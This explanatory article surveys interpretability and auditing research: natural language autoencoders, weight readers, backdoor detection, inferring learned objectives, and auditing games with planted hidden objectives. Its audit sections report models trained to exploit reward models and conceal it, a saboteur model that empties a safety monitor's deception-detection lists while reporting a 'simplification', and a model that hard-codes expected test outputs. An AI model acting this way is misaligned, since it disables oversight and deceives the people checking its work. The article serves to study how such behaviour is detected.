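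In the hardest test, AI auditors had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could trace the model's odd habits to this cause without access to its training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer, and descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer covered some of the odd habits but never mentioned reward models.

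### Descriptions that identify without describing

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about its details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several nearby tokens. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These findings cover only claims that can be checked against the text, and the error rate for claims about the model's internal state is unknown.

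Training rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they are true, so it may not remove false claims. Suppose the verbalizer outputs the same king's name whenever a text is about Korean court records. The reconstructor can learn to map that name to the right kind of activation, even if the king appears in none of the texts. The team's data fit this explanation. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related topic damaged it more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one.

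Chalnev, a researcher who independently developed a similar system, reported the same gap between identifying activations and describing them. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his system's descriptions were good enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better at telling what kind of text the activations came from. Another critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), states the objection more bluntly in its title.

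Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. It must therefore depend mostly on what the words mean rather than on a secret code.

Tests in which researchers planted the answer also suggest that the descriptions can be right about things the text doesn't mention. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the activations of Taboo models and those of the models they came from, and had an autoencoder describe it. This recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

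### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Models trained to read activations, like labels for neurons, can miss behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody tried. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* with Diff Interpretation Tuning, which makes a model describe how fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) has changed it.

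Goel and colleagues built an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits onto any fine-tuned version of one base model and lets it answer questions such as "What topic were you trained on?" They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each of which brings up a secret topic only if a message begins with a certain code. When asked whether language models are smart, one version compares language models to basketball stars if the code is there and answers normally if it isn't. The team trained a single adapter to make 4,660 of these versions name their topics, and kept the other 100 for testing.

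With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the adapter's answers on the test models averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI that guessed the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code, although its training had included no such trigger. It can therefore find a behaviour that random queries would almost certainly miss.

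But the adapter couldn't identify what triggers the behaviour. When the team trained a new version to report the secret code instead of the topic, it was right in 0 of 100 cases for each of five base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this task may be harder in principle. For example, a program might print "yes" only if the scrambled form of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be practically impossible. Astra also never found the poisoned language model's trigger.

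The adapter also did not work outside the task it was trained on. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned other models on news stories and trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind those stories. The second adapter scored 4.22 on this task, while the topic adapter scored 1.25. The news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden topics.

It isn't clear that this is weight reading. The fine-tuned model has to run to answer, so the adapter may be reading its activations. Goel and colleagues leave the question open.

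### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) gave a reader model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B, only the weights of other networks. These networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each, which sort four-token sequences into ten classes. Software turned each row of 8 or 16 weights into a single token for the reader.

They first tried to teach the reader to predict a subject network's output. It learned the basic operation, which is multiplying a weight matrix by a list of activations, rather suddenly. On a test with ten possible answers, its accuracy stayed near 10% for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to 92%.

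The next task was to work through a whole block of the network in one pass, which means multiplying by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. The reader got stuck at 45%. The block adds its result to its input,

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{mlp}(h)$$

and a classifier that uses only $h$, ignoring the matrices, gets 45.1%. The reader had learned to do just that. Since guessing would have been right only 10% of the time, somebody who didn't know about the shortcut could have taken 45% as a sign that it was reading the weights.

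Kabra and colleagues concluded that the reader couldn't chain several operations in a single pass, so they split the work up. They ran the reader five times for each forward pass of the subject network, once per matrix, and ordinary code did everything in between. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. But ordinary code can also multiply matrices, and does so exactly. The result shows that a language model can take in weights as tokens and calculate with them, but it gives little evidence about whether the model can tell what the weights are for.

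In the second half of the project, they trained readers to diagnose networks instead of simulating them. The training set contained about 4,400 networks, most with a deliberate defect such as dead neurons or unusually large attention weights, and the reader answered 17 fixed questions about them. The team then tested the reader on networks with a backdoor, where one trigger token makes the network output the attacker's chosen class. None of the training networks had a backdoor, although some came close because one token favoured one class wherever it appeared.

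The results are given as the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the easiest kind of backdoor alone, the reader scored 0.93. On a mixture of four kinds, its overall score was 0.81:

| Backdoor | Hand-designed statistic | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| First position, trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
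| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| First position, with a much fainter trace in the weights | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The reader does reasonably well on all four attacks, while the hand-designed statistic works well on the attack it suits but no better than guessing on two of the others. However, when set to catch 94% of the easiest backdoors, the reader also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in a thousand had a backdoor, an auditor would investigate about 200 clean networks for every backdoored one.

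Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the reader detects statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism. Another experiment supports this. A reader that started from the simulator's training, and so had already learned something about how these networks compute, scored 0.73 on the mixture, while one that started from scratch scored 0.81.

A larger network's weights may not fit in the input of the model that has to read them. *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, a set of research notes, uses the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and can read 131,072 tokens at a time. Even if each token carried 4,096 weights, only 6.7% of the model's weights would fit in its own input.

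### Recovering a program

A model could also translate a whole network into a program, rather than answer questions about it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs in RASP, a simple programming language designed around what transformers can do. They used a tool called Tracr to convert each program into the weights of a transformer, then trained a model to recover the program from the weights. For 73% of new networks, the model wrote a program that does the same thing as the original, and 26% of its programs were identical to the original.

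This approach can supply as many correct answers as needed, but only for unrealistic networks. Tracr's weights are mostly zero and neatly arranged, unlike the dense, messy weights that training produces. The programs had at most 12 lines, and Thurnherr and Riesen say that even these can take a person some minutes to understand. The model that read the weights was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it read. At that ratio, reading a model with a trillion weights would require one with a quadrillion.

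*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recovered programs from networks that had learned their task through training. Its method, MIPS, is a fixed procedure, not a trained reader. It looks for integers or bits hidden in the activations of a small recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time. For example, if a unit only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS rewrites the values as 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and treats the unit as storing those integers. In a network that adds binary numbers, the activations form four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. MIPS then tabulates how the network updates these integers or bits and searches for the simplest formula that fits.

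MIPS produced a correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The team made the problem easier by searching for the smallest network that could learn each task, whereas an auditor can't choose which network to interpret.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small trained transformers. They rewrote each transformer as an exact but unwieldy RASP program, then intervened on the program's components to find a small part that was sufficient on its own. This often produced a simple program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

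### Where would the answers come from?

A trained reader doesn't need a person to supply the right hypothesis when it reads a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle whether Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian, but it appeared in the descriptions unprompted. A superhuman AI could build far larger readers and run them on every layer of a network.

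*Quick thoughts on meta-models* calls training the weakest part of the meta-model idea, because nobody has a collection of fully interpreted models to learn from. It suggests training many networks to follow randomly generated flow charts, then training a meta-model to recover each network's chart from its weights. These weights would be messier than Tracr's, but the correct chart for each network would still be known.

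No one knows for certain what objectives a frontier network has. Developers can plant objectives in test networks, train a reader on those, and hope it also recognises objectives that nobody planted. The evidence that readers can generalise beyond their training is mixed. Activation oracles trained on ordinary text found secrets in models they had never encountered, and they generally improved as Karvonen and colleagues added more varied training tasks. Goel and colleagues' adapters failed to generalise even from hidden topics to news headlines, which the team attributes to too little variety in the training data. Both teams worked with models that had been changed in one narrow way, whereas a commercial model's training changes many things at once.

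A superhuman AI could supply more varied training examples. It could also work out how some real networks function through slow experiments, then use its conclusions as labels to train a model that interprets networks quickly. But that model would learn any mistakes in the labels, and testing it on other networks labelled by the same AI wouldn't expose them.

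## Can an interpreter find out what a network is trying to achieve?

A learned objective is an outcome that a network's computation selects actions to bring about. A network may have one, several or none, and it can be hard to tell which from its behaviour alone. For example, three networks could control the heating in identical houses and all keep them at about 20 degrees through an ordinary winter.

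One network, like the thermostat network, picks the action it predicts will bring the room's temperature closest to the setting.

Another network follows simple rules, such as turning the heating on when the temperature falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. Nothing inside it represents a comfortable room. Somebody who said it tries to keep the house at 20 degrees would summarise its behaviour well, but would wrongly expect it to switch on the air conditioning in a heatwave.

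The last network minimises the gap when somebody is at home and the electricity bill when the house is empty. An interpreter who studied it only when somebody was at home would correctly identify the first objective but miss the second.

### Two goals that fit the same actions

People usually infer goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this requires further assumptions. Their paper was about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent.

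They describe an agent with a reward function $R$, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the agent does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to infer the reward function $R$. But for any $\pi$ and any $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ from $R$, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$.

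Suppose a heating network is in a room at 18 degrees with the setting at 20, and each action changes the temperature by at most one degree. The network heats the room. Here are three accounts of why, with the reward that each assigns to every action:

| Action | Gap afterwards | It wants comfort | It wants discomfort | It wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
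| Cool | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Planner | | Picks the highest reward | Picks the lowest reward | Always moves towards the setting |

The "discomfort" account describes an agent that wants people to freeze but always chooses the actions that least serve that goal. It predicts exactly the same actions as the "comfort" account in every room and at every setting, so observation can't refute it, however absurd it sounds. A second device built to help the first, using this account of its goal, would make the room colder, for example by opening the windows in January.

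Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account that fits, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. The "discomfort" account is about as short as the "comfort" account, since it only adds two minus signs. The "nothing" account is among the shortest possible because it contains little more than the policy itself.

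They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account of a human being is longer than these absurd ones, because it has to include the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what the agent is likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions. People read each other's preferences all the time, which suggests that they already share many of the assumptions needed.

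### Does access to the mechanism remove the ambiguity?

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees everything the agent does but knows nothing about how it decides. An interpreter with the weights can rule out many more explanations of its behavior. If the heating network calculates a gap for each action and compares the results, it isn't running on habits. The interpreter can confirm this by reversing the sign of the weight that connects the gap to the score, a weight that a network running on habits doesn't have. The change should make the network cool a cold room.

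Even this doesn't rule out the "discomfort" account. Someone could still describe a network that selects the smallest gap as one that wants a large gap and chooses backwards. The definition of a learned objective excludes that description because it refers to the outcome the computation selects, however someone labels the intermediate numbers. But the definition is itself a normative assumption. Most people would accept it, since it's mild, but no interpreter, however capable, can read it from the weights.

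A more practical difficulty is that the gap might be between the setting and the room's temperature, or between the setting and the thermometer's reading. The reading matches the room's temperature until somebody holds a candle under the thermometer. If the network estimates the room's temperature separately from the reading, the weights determine which of the two sets the score, and an interpreter could find out without waiting for a candle. If the network has only the reading, it has no other quantity to aim at, so its objective concerns the reading even though its owner cared only about the room.

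So an interpreter can use the mechanism to answer most of the questions that behaviour leaves open, as long as the network contains something like a gap and the interpreter can recognise it. Networks that play simple games are good for testing this, because researchers know what the games reward.

### Agents that solve mazes and push boxes

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, so heading for the corner earned the same reward as heading for the cheese. More tests can tell these two goals apart, which they can't do for comfort and discomfort. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They concluded that it had several goals and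 that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

They also found eleven channels in the middle of the network that track where the cheese is. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. When they edited these channels to mark a different square, the network often headed for that square instead. This is good evidence that the channels represent a goal and don't just record what is in the maze. But the edits gave only partial control, because the network also stores the cheese's location elsewhere and the channels represent only one of its goals.

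Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so it rewards planning ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They could read from its activations the direction from which the player would later step onto each square and the direction in which the player would push a box off it. Together these directions form a plan, and editing the plan changed the route the network took.

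In both studies, people ran the networks and read their activations rather than working from the weights alone. They also knew what to look for. When the Sokoban team located the plan, they already knew its purpose was to get boxes onto marked squares. Somebody inspecting a new language model has no list of candidate goals to look for.

### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers test auditors on language models by planting a hidden objective or habit in a model and challenging somebody to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that the exploits served a common aim, because separately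 trained habits would not have included the unrewarded exploits.

Three of the four human teams found the objective. The team that failed could only chat with the model, while the other three also had its weights and its training data. Since those three had both, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported an AI agent's results on the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and Anthropic found that the last two were both key to winning. On its own, the agent won 13% of the time, and its losses were often due to fixating on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If each agent had an independent 13% chance, at least one in a group of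 ten would win 75% of the time, so a good part of the difficulty may be recognising which agent is right. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game, so these figures may be too high.

A later benchmark is less favourable to interpretability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including a secret preference for Russia's interests, flattery, and scepticism about AI regulation. It planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. It then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models in all. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

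The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with chat alone. The best tool, which needs no access to the network's internals, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model writes the openings of many different texts, and the model under audit continues each one outside the usual chat format. The tool worked best on models trained on documents, presumably because they reproduced parts of those documents.

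White-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models. They made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. In the hardest quarter, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but couldn't use it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that outputs only the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating. A more capable interpreter might well have made the connection with the same tools, so these success rates reflect Haiku 4.5's ability more than what the network's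 internals contain.

A high score also doesn't show that an agent has found a model's objective. One of the planted behaviours is that the model "secretly wants" its users to become attached to it. The team planted this behaviour through conversations or documents, and verified only that the model then behaved accordingly. An agent that reports the behaviour gets full marks whether the model pursues attachment as an outcome or has only learned a warm, clinging style of conversation.

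### Goals that show up only at work

Anthropic tested its own safety checks on models whose bad behaviour depends on context. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work. They mostly behaved normally elsewhere, apart from some sabotage on other coding tasks. The team didn't train them to hide what they were doing. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these three models and two harmless ones. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to judge them.

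He classified all five correctly. The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear examples of sabotage by the other two and described each accurately, but it lost these examples when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. As with the pooled agents in the earlier game, the hard part was knowing which findings mattered.

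In one of these conversations, an engineer asks a model to repair a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory. The model empties the lists of phrases that the monitor uses to detect deception and self-preservation, and reports that it has simplified the program. This does reduce memory use, and a careless engineer might have done the same, so the conversation alone doesn't establish that the model's goal was sabotage. In another conversation, a model mentions its "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic in its written reasoning, which leaves much less doubt. But a model trained to conceal its goal might never write such a sentence, in which case an auditor would need other evidence, perhaps from the weights.

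### Audits from the weights alone

Goworek and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could audit language models without running them or any other code. For the main test, they trained pairs of small models with 190 million weights each. One model in each pair was clean, and the other was poisoned to write gibberish whenever its input contained the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Astra could open the weight files and had to identify which of the two models was poisoned.

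The team also trained four adapters that each give a language model a persona. Of the two harmless personas, one explains everything as if to a child and the other is gloomy and reluctant to help. Of the two malicious ones, one always lies and the other runs a scam. Astra received one harmless and one malicious adapter and had to pick the malicious one. In a harder version, the malicious adapter had a backdoor, so it inserted harmful links or refused to help only after a keyword appeared.

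Each task has two possible answers, so a coin would be right half the time. The chance that a coin gets at least $k$ answers right in $n$ attempts is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}$$

which gives the last column here:

| What Astra had to pick | Correct | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned after training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
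| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Backdoored adapter, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Backdoored adapter, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Astra clearly did better than chance on the model poisoned throughout training and on the malicious adapters. Its score of seven out of ten on the model poisoned after training is not enough to show that it could recognise that model, and it did no better than chance on the backdoored adapters.

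Even the score of 10 out of 10 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten runs used the same two models. It shows that Astra wasn't choosing at random, but a bad rule that happened to favour the right model would also have scored 10 out of 10. Similarly, the 23 correct answers come from only four possible pairs of adapters.

Astra's reasons suggest that its rule was rough. In all ten runs, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained values in one model and looked untouched in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they were more likely a by-product of the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra also thought, wrongly, that the model poisoned afterwards had learned to stop writing too early. For the malicious adapters, it looked at where the weights had changed most. It never found a trigger or described what a poisoned model or a malicious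 adapter does.

The test was also easier than a real audit because Astra had a clean model to compare with and knew that exactly one of the two was bad. An auditor of a new commercial model has one set of weights and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

### What the sycophancy tests measured

In the sycophancy tests on Gemma 3 270M, Astra was right in 0 of 4 attempts from the weights alone, and Opus was right in 6 of 6. Coin flips would produce 0 of 4 about 6% of the time and 6 of 6 about 1.6% of the time. But Opus made two attempts at each of three pairs and gave the same answer for the same reason both times, so it is fairer to count its result as 3 of 3, which coin flips would produce one time in eight.

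The two tests also differed. Kundu trained new pairs of models for Opus, and gave it the list of tokens and the weights that represent each one, so Opus could work out which tokens an attention head copies. It measured how strongly each head copies answer labels, such as A to D, compared with random tokens, and picked the model whose late heads copied labels more. Astra may not have had the same information. These results therefore don't support ranking Opus and Astra against each other, and Kundu doesn't do so.

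Kundu's training data also made the difference unusually easy to see. Every question included a user's hesitant suggestion, and about half of the questions had a label as the answer. Training rewarded one model in each pair for the correct answer and the other for the user's suggestion. The sycophantic models learned to agree every time. The honest ones agreed with a wrong suggestion 16% to 23% of the time, but did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. Opus was therefore right to look for copying, because it was comparing a network that copies labels with one that doesn't.

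A network can copy a label without aiming to please anyone. A network that repeats whichever option the user mentions would give the same replies to all of Kundu's questions as one that picks answers to win approval. A researcher could try to tell them apart with a prompt in which the user says, "I think it's B, but I can't stand people who just agree with me." The copying network would still answer B, while the approval-seeking one should look for another answer.

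## Do networks become harder to interpret as they grow more capable?

Most successes at interpreting networks so far involve small ones, such as the game-playing networks that GPT-6 Astra identified. Leading language models are far larger. If the difficulty of interpreting networks grows faster than interpreters improve, a better interpreter won't be enough to understand them.

### Size and capability

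A network can be hard to interpret because it has many components, because the components interact in many ways, or because it uses concepts the interpreter doesn't know.

The number of components and possible interactions depends on the network's size. A standard transformer with $L$ layers of width $d$ has about $4dL$ neurons and $12d^2L$ weights, leaving out the tables that convert tokens into activations and back. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of width 1,600. Doubling the width would change the numbers as follows:

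| | GPT-2 XL | Twice as wide | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 307,200 | 614,400 | 2× |
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 5.9 billion | 4× |
| Pairs of neurons | 47 billion | 189 billion | 4× |
| Groups of three neurons | 4.8 quadrillion | 39 quadrillion | 8× |

Whether a network uses unfamiliar concepts depends on what it has learned. Training changes none of the numbers in the table, so an untrained network, which can't do anything, has as many pairs of neurons as it will after training. Networks can also become more capable without becoming larger. Qwen3.5-0.8B has about half as many weights as GPT-2 XL, but with thinking off it solves 41% of a set of maths problems that are far beyond GPT-2 XL. And a network can be strange without being large or capable, like the small transformer that added numbers using a Fourier transform.

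Size and capability usually grow together because developers build larger networks to get more capable ones. A study that compares a small model with a large one therefore often can't show whether size or capability made the large one harder to interpret.

### What it would cost to read every weight

Kundu measured how much text a network's weights take up. One of the Atari networks, with 13,586 weights, came to about 35,800 tokens when each weight was written as a whole number of thousandths, or 2.6 tokens per weight. Ordinary decimals took 4.6. Rounding to hundredths saved almost nothing. At 2.6 tokens per weight and the $4 per million input tokens that Kundu paid for Opus 5.5, larger networks would cost this much to read once:

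| Network | Weights | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player | 13,586 | 35,800 | $0.14 |
| Kundu's character-level language models | 7.1 million | 19 million | $75 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | 2.1 billion | $8,400 |
| A leading language model | 1 trillion | 2.6 trillion | $10 million |

Ten million dollars is probably much less than it costs to train a model with a trillion weights, so cost is a smaller obstacle than the fact that no reader could see all the weights at once. A reader that takes in a million tokens at a time would see about 380,000 weights, so it would need 2.6 million sessions to read a trillion. If a computation depended on weights from two different sessions, the reader would have to know which of about 3.5 trillion pairs of sessions to compare. A purpose-built reader could pack more weights into each token, but even at 4,096 weights per token, a trillion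 weights would fill 244 million tokens.

Kundu gave Opus networks of up to 28,000 weights as text, and larger ones as arrays that it could analyse in Python. The models in the sycophancy test had 100 million trainable weights. Printing one of them would have taken 264 million tokens, more than five times the input for all ten experiments. With Python, all 12 runs of that test used 3.6 million tokens in total.

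Realistically, then, an interpreter has a computer process the weights and reads only the results. Liu and Yang's experiments also suggest this, since Astra could handle much larger networks with a calculator than without one. A computer can multiply matrices of any size that fits in its memory. It's less clear whether the results from a larger network are as easy to understand.

### Evidence from 2023

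The best-known evidence that larger networks are harder to interpret comes from OpenAI's project in which GPT-4 labelled neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, its explanation scores "plummet" as the subject network grows. OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain. SASC, a different method tested on a different network, BERT, also scored worse in later layers.

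But scores can fall even if the neurons make just as much sense. Suppose a 20-token text mentions four citrus fruits, one of them a lemon, and GPT-4 explains a neuron as "citrus fruit". If the neuron responds equally to all four, the explanation scores 1. If it responds only to the lemon, the same explanation scores 0.46. GPT-4's explanations were often too general in this way. If Cammarata is right that neurons in larger networks respond to narrower concepts, their scores would fall even though a better explainer could describe each neuron in one word.

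*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found neither a decline nor an improvement in interpretability as image-recognition networks grew. To test how well people could predict what activates a unit, the researchers showed them nine images that strongly activated it and nine that barely did, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people about nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights.

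With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest designs scored slightly lower than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network with the cat-and-car neuron. When the examples were computer-generated images made to activate the unit strongly, the more accurate networks tended to score lower.

Zimmermann and colleagues partly separated size from training by comparing two versions of one design, ResNet-50, one trained on 1 million images and the other on 400 million. They found no practically relevant difference in interpretability. But the task was easy, because the two new images were the ones with the most extreme activations. People did much worse when the researchers chose less extreme images, so a score of 80% doesn't mean people understood 80% of the units.

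Methods for finding circuits also worked on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-2 XL. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how Chinchilla gets from the content of the right answer to its letter in a multiple-choice test. The researchers used existing techniques to identify a small set of attention heads and other components responsible for the letter. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as "the third item". But this only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random ones. The study shows that researchers can locate a circuit in a large network, but that explaining it fully is harder.

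These networks are small or old by the standards of 2026, and none outperformed people at most tasks. The results provide little evidence about what happens when a network knows more than its interpreter.

### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) reports that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected networks to become easier to interpret as they grew, and then harder again. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the post, stressed that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

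The curve starts high because people can understand very simple models, such as a formula that predicts a house's price from its size. It falls for somewhat more capable networks, which lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and represent confused versions instead. It rises again once networks can represent the real concepts. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. He expected the rise to continue until networks reached about human level, after which their concepts would still be clear-cut but increasingly alien to people.

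The study by Zimmermann and colleagues is evidence against the rising part of the curve, at least for image networks. InceptionV1 was the oldest and smallest network they tested, and several networks with higher accuracy were no easier to interpret. They didn't test AlexNet, so Olah's comparison with it could be right even if the trend he proposed is wrong.

Hubinger disagreed with Olah about the final fall in interpretability, which matters most for a superhuman interpreter. He thought the fall might only reflect the assumption that a person does the interpreting. With an "amplified overseer", such as a person working with AI systems, interpretability might level off or even keep rising. A concept alien to people may be familiar to an AI as capable as the network it studies. But the AI would have to explain the concept to people who have no word for it, so they could still struggle to check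 its work.

Olah was also less worried than many others about the number of components. He expected a complete explanation of a network to resemble computer code, perhaps as long as the core of the Linux operating system, but still understandable to people willing to put in the effort. On this view, a network with more components takes more work to understand, but only unfamiliar concepts would make it incomprehensible.

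### A measurement of larger language models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that networks become easier to interpret in one respect and harder in another as they grow. They studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same things in independently trained models. To find them, they ran pairs of similarly sized models on the same 10 million tokens, compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, and kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The models had about 100 million to 30 billion weights.

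The number of Rosetta neurons, $R$, grew with the total number of neurons, $x$, according to

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the models and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest models to the largest, the number of neurons rose about 50-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million. With these values of $\alpha$, the number of Rosetta neurons would rise only 7- to 15-fold, and their share of all neurons would fall by a factor of three to seven. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend, so it isn't just a result of having more neurons to compare.

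As models grew, the Rosetta neurons also became more selective, more likely to have a single meaning, and more specialised in subjects such as code and mathematics. The other neurons stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition. A network's most useful features get their own neurons, while the rest share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. A larger network has room for more neurons with a single meaning, but it also learns many more minor features, so the number of shared neurons grows faster.

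This fits Olah's idea, but only for a shrinking minority of neurons, and it conflicts with Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main function. The finding and Cammarata's view could both be partly right, because his standard is looser and a neuron with no counterpart in another model may still have a clear meaning. Dravid and colleagues followed the same measure across many model sizes, which Cammarata hasn't done in any published detail. But they measured whether neurons are shared and selective. They didn't try to explain every neuron at each size and record how often they succeeded.

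### Networks built to be interpretable

The trend could also depend on how developers train their networks. OpenAI found in 2023 that models with different activation functions (the rule a neuron applies to its total, such as ReLU) got better explanation scores. Gao and colleagues made a much larger change in their weight-sparse transformers, such as the one with the quotation-mark circuit. Their training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few dozen others instead of thousands.

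Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the width while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the model more capable. So a larger network isn't necessarily harder to interpret. With more neurons but the same number of connections, there is less need for one neuron to serve several functions, and each neuron has fewer interactions to trace.

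Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from a year later, still describes this as a challenge. A model with a trillion weights has at least ten thousand times as many. Even in the networks Gao and colleagues studied, some behaviours were harder to explain than closing a quotation. For example, the team could only partly explain how a model keeps track of a variable's type.

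Weight-sparse models also take a huge amount of compute to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever train frontier models directly with their method. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3 and use what they learn from it to study more capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's, but those results are preliminary.

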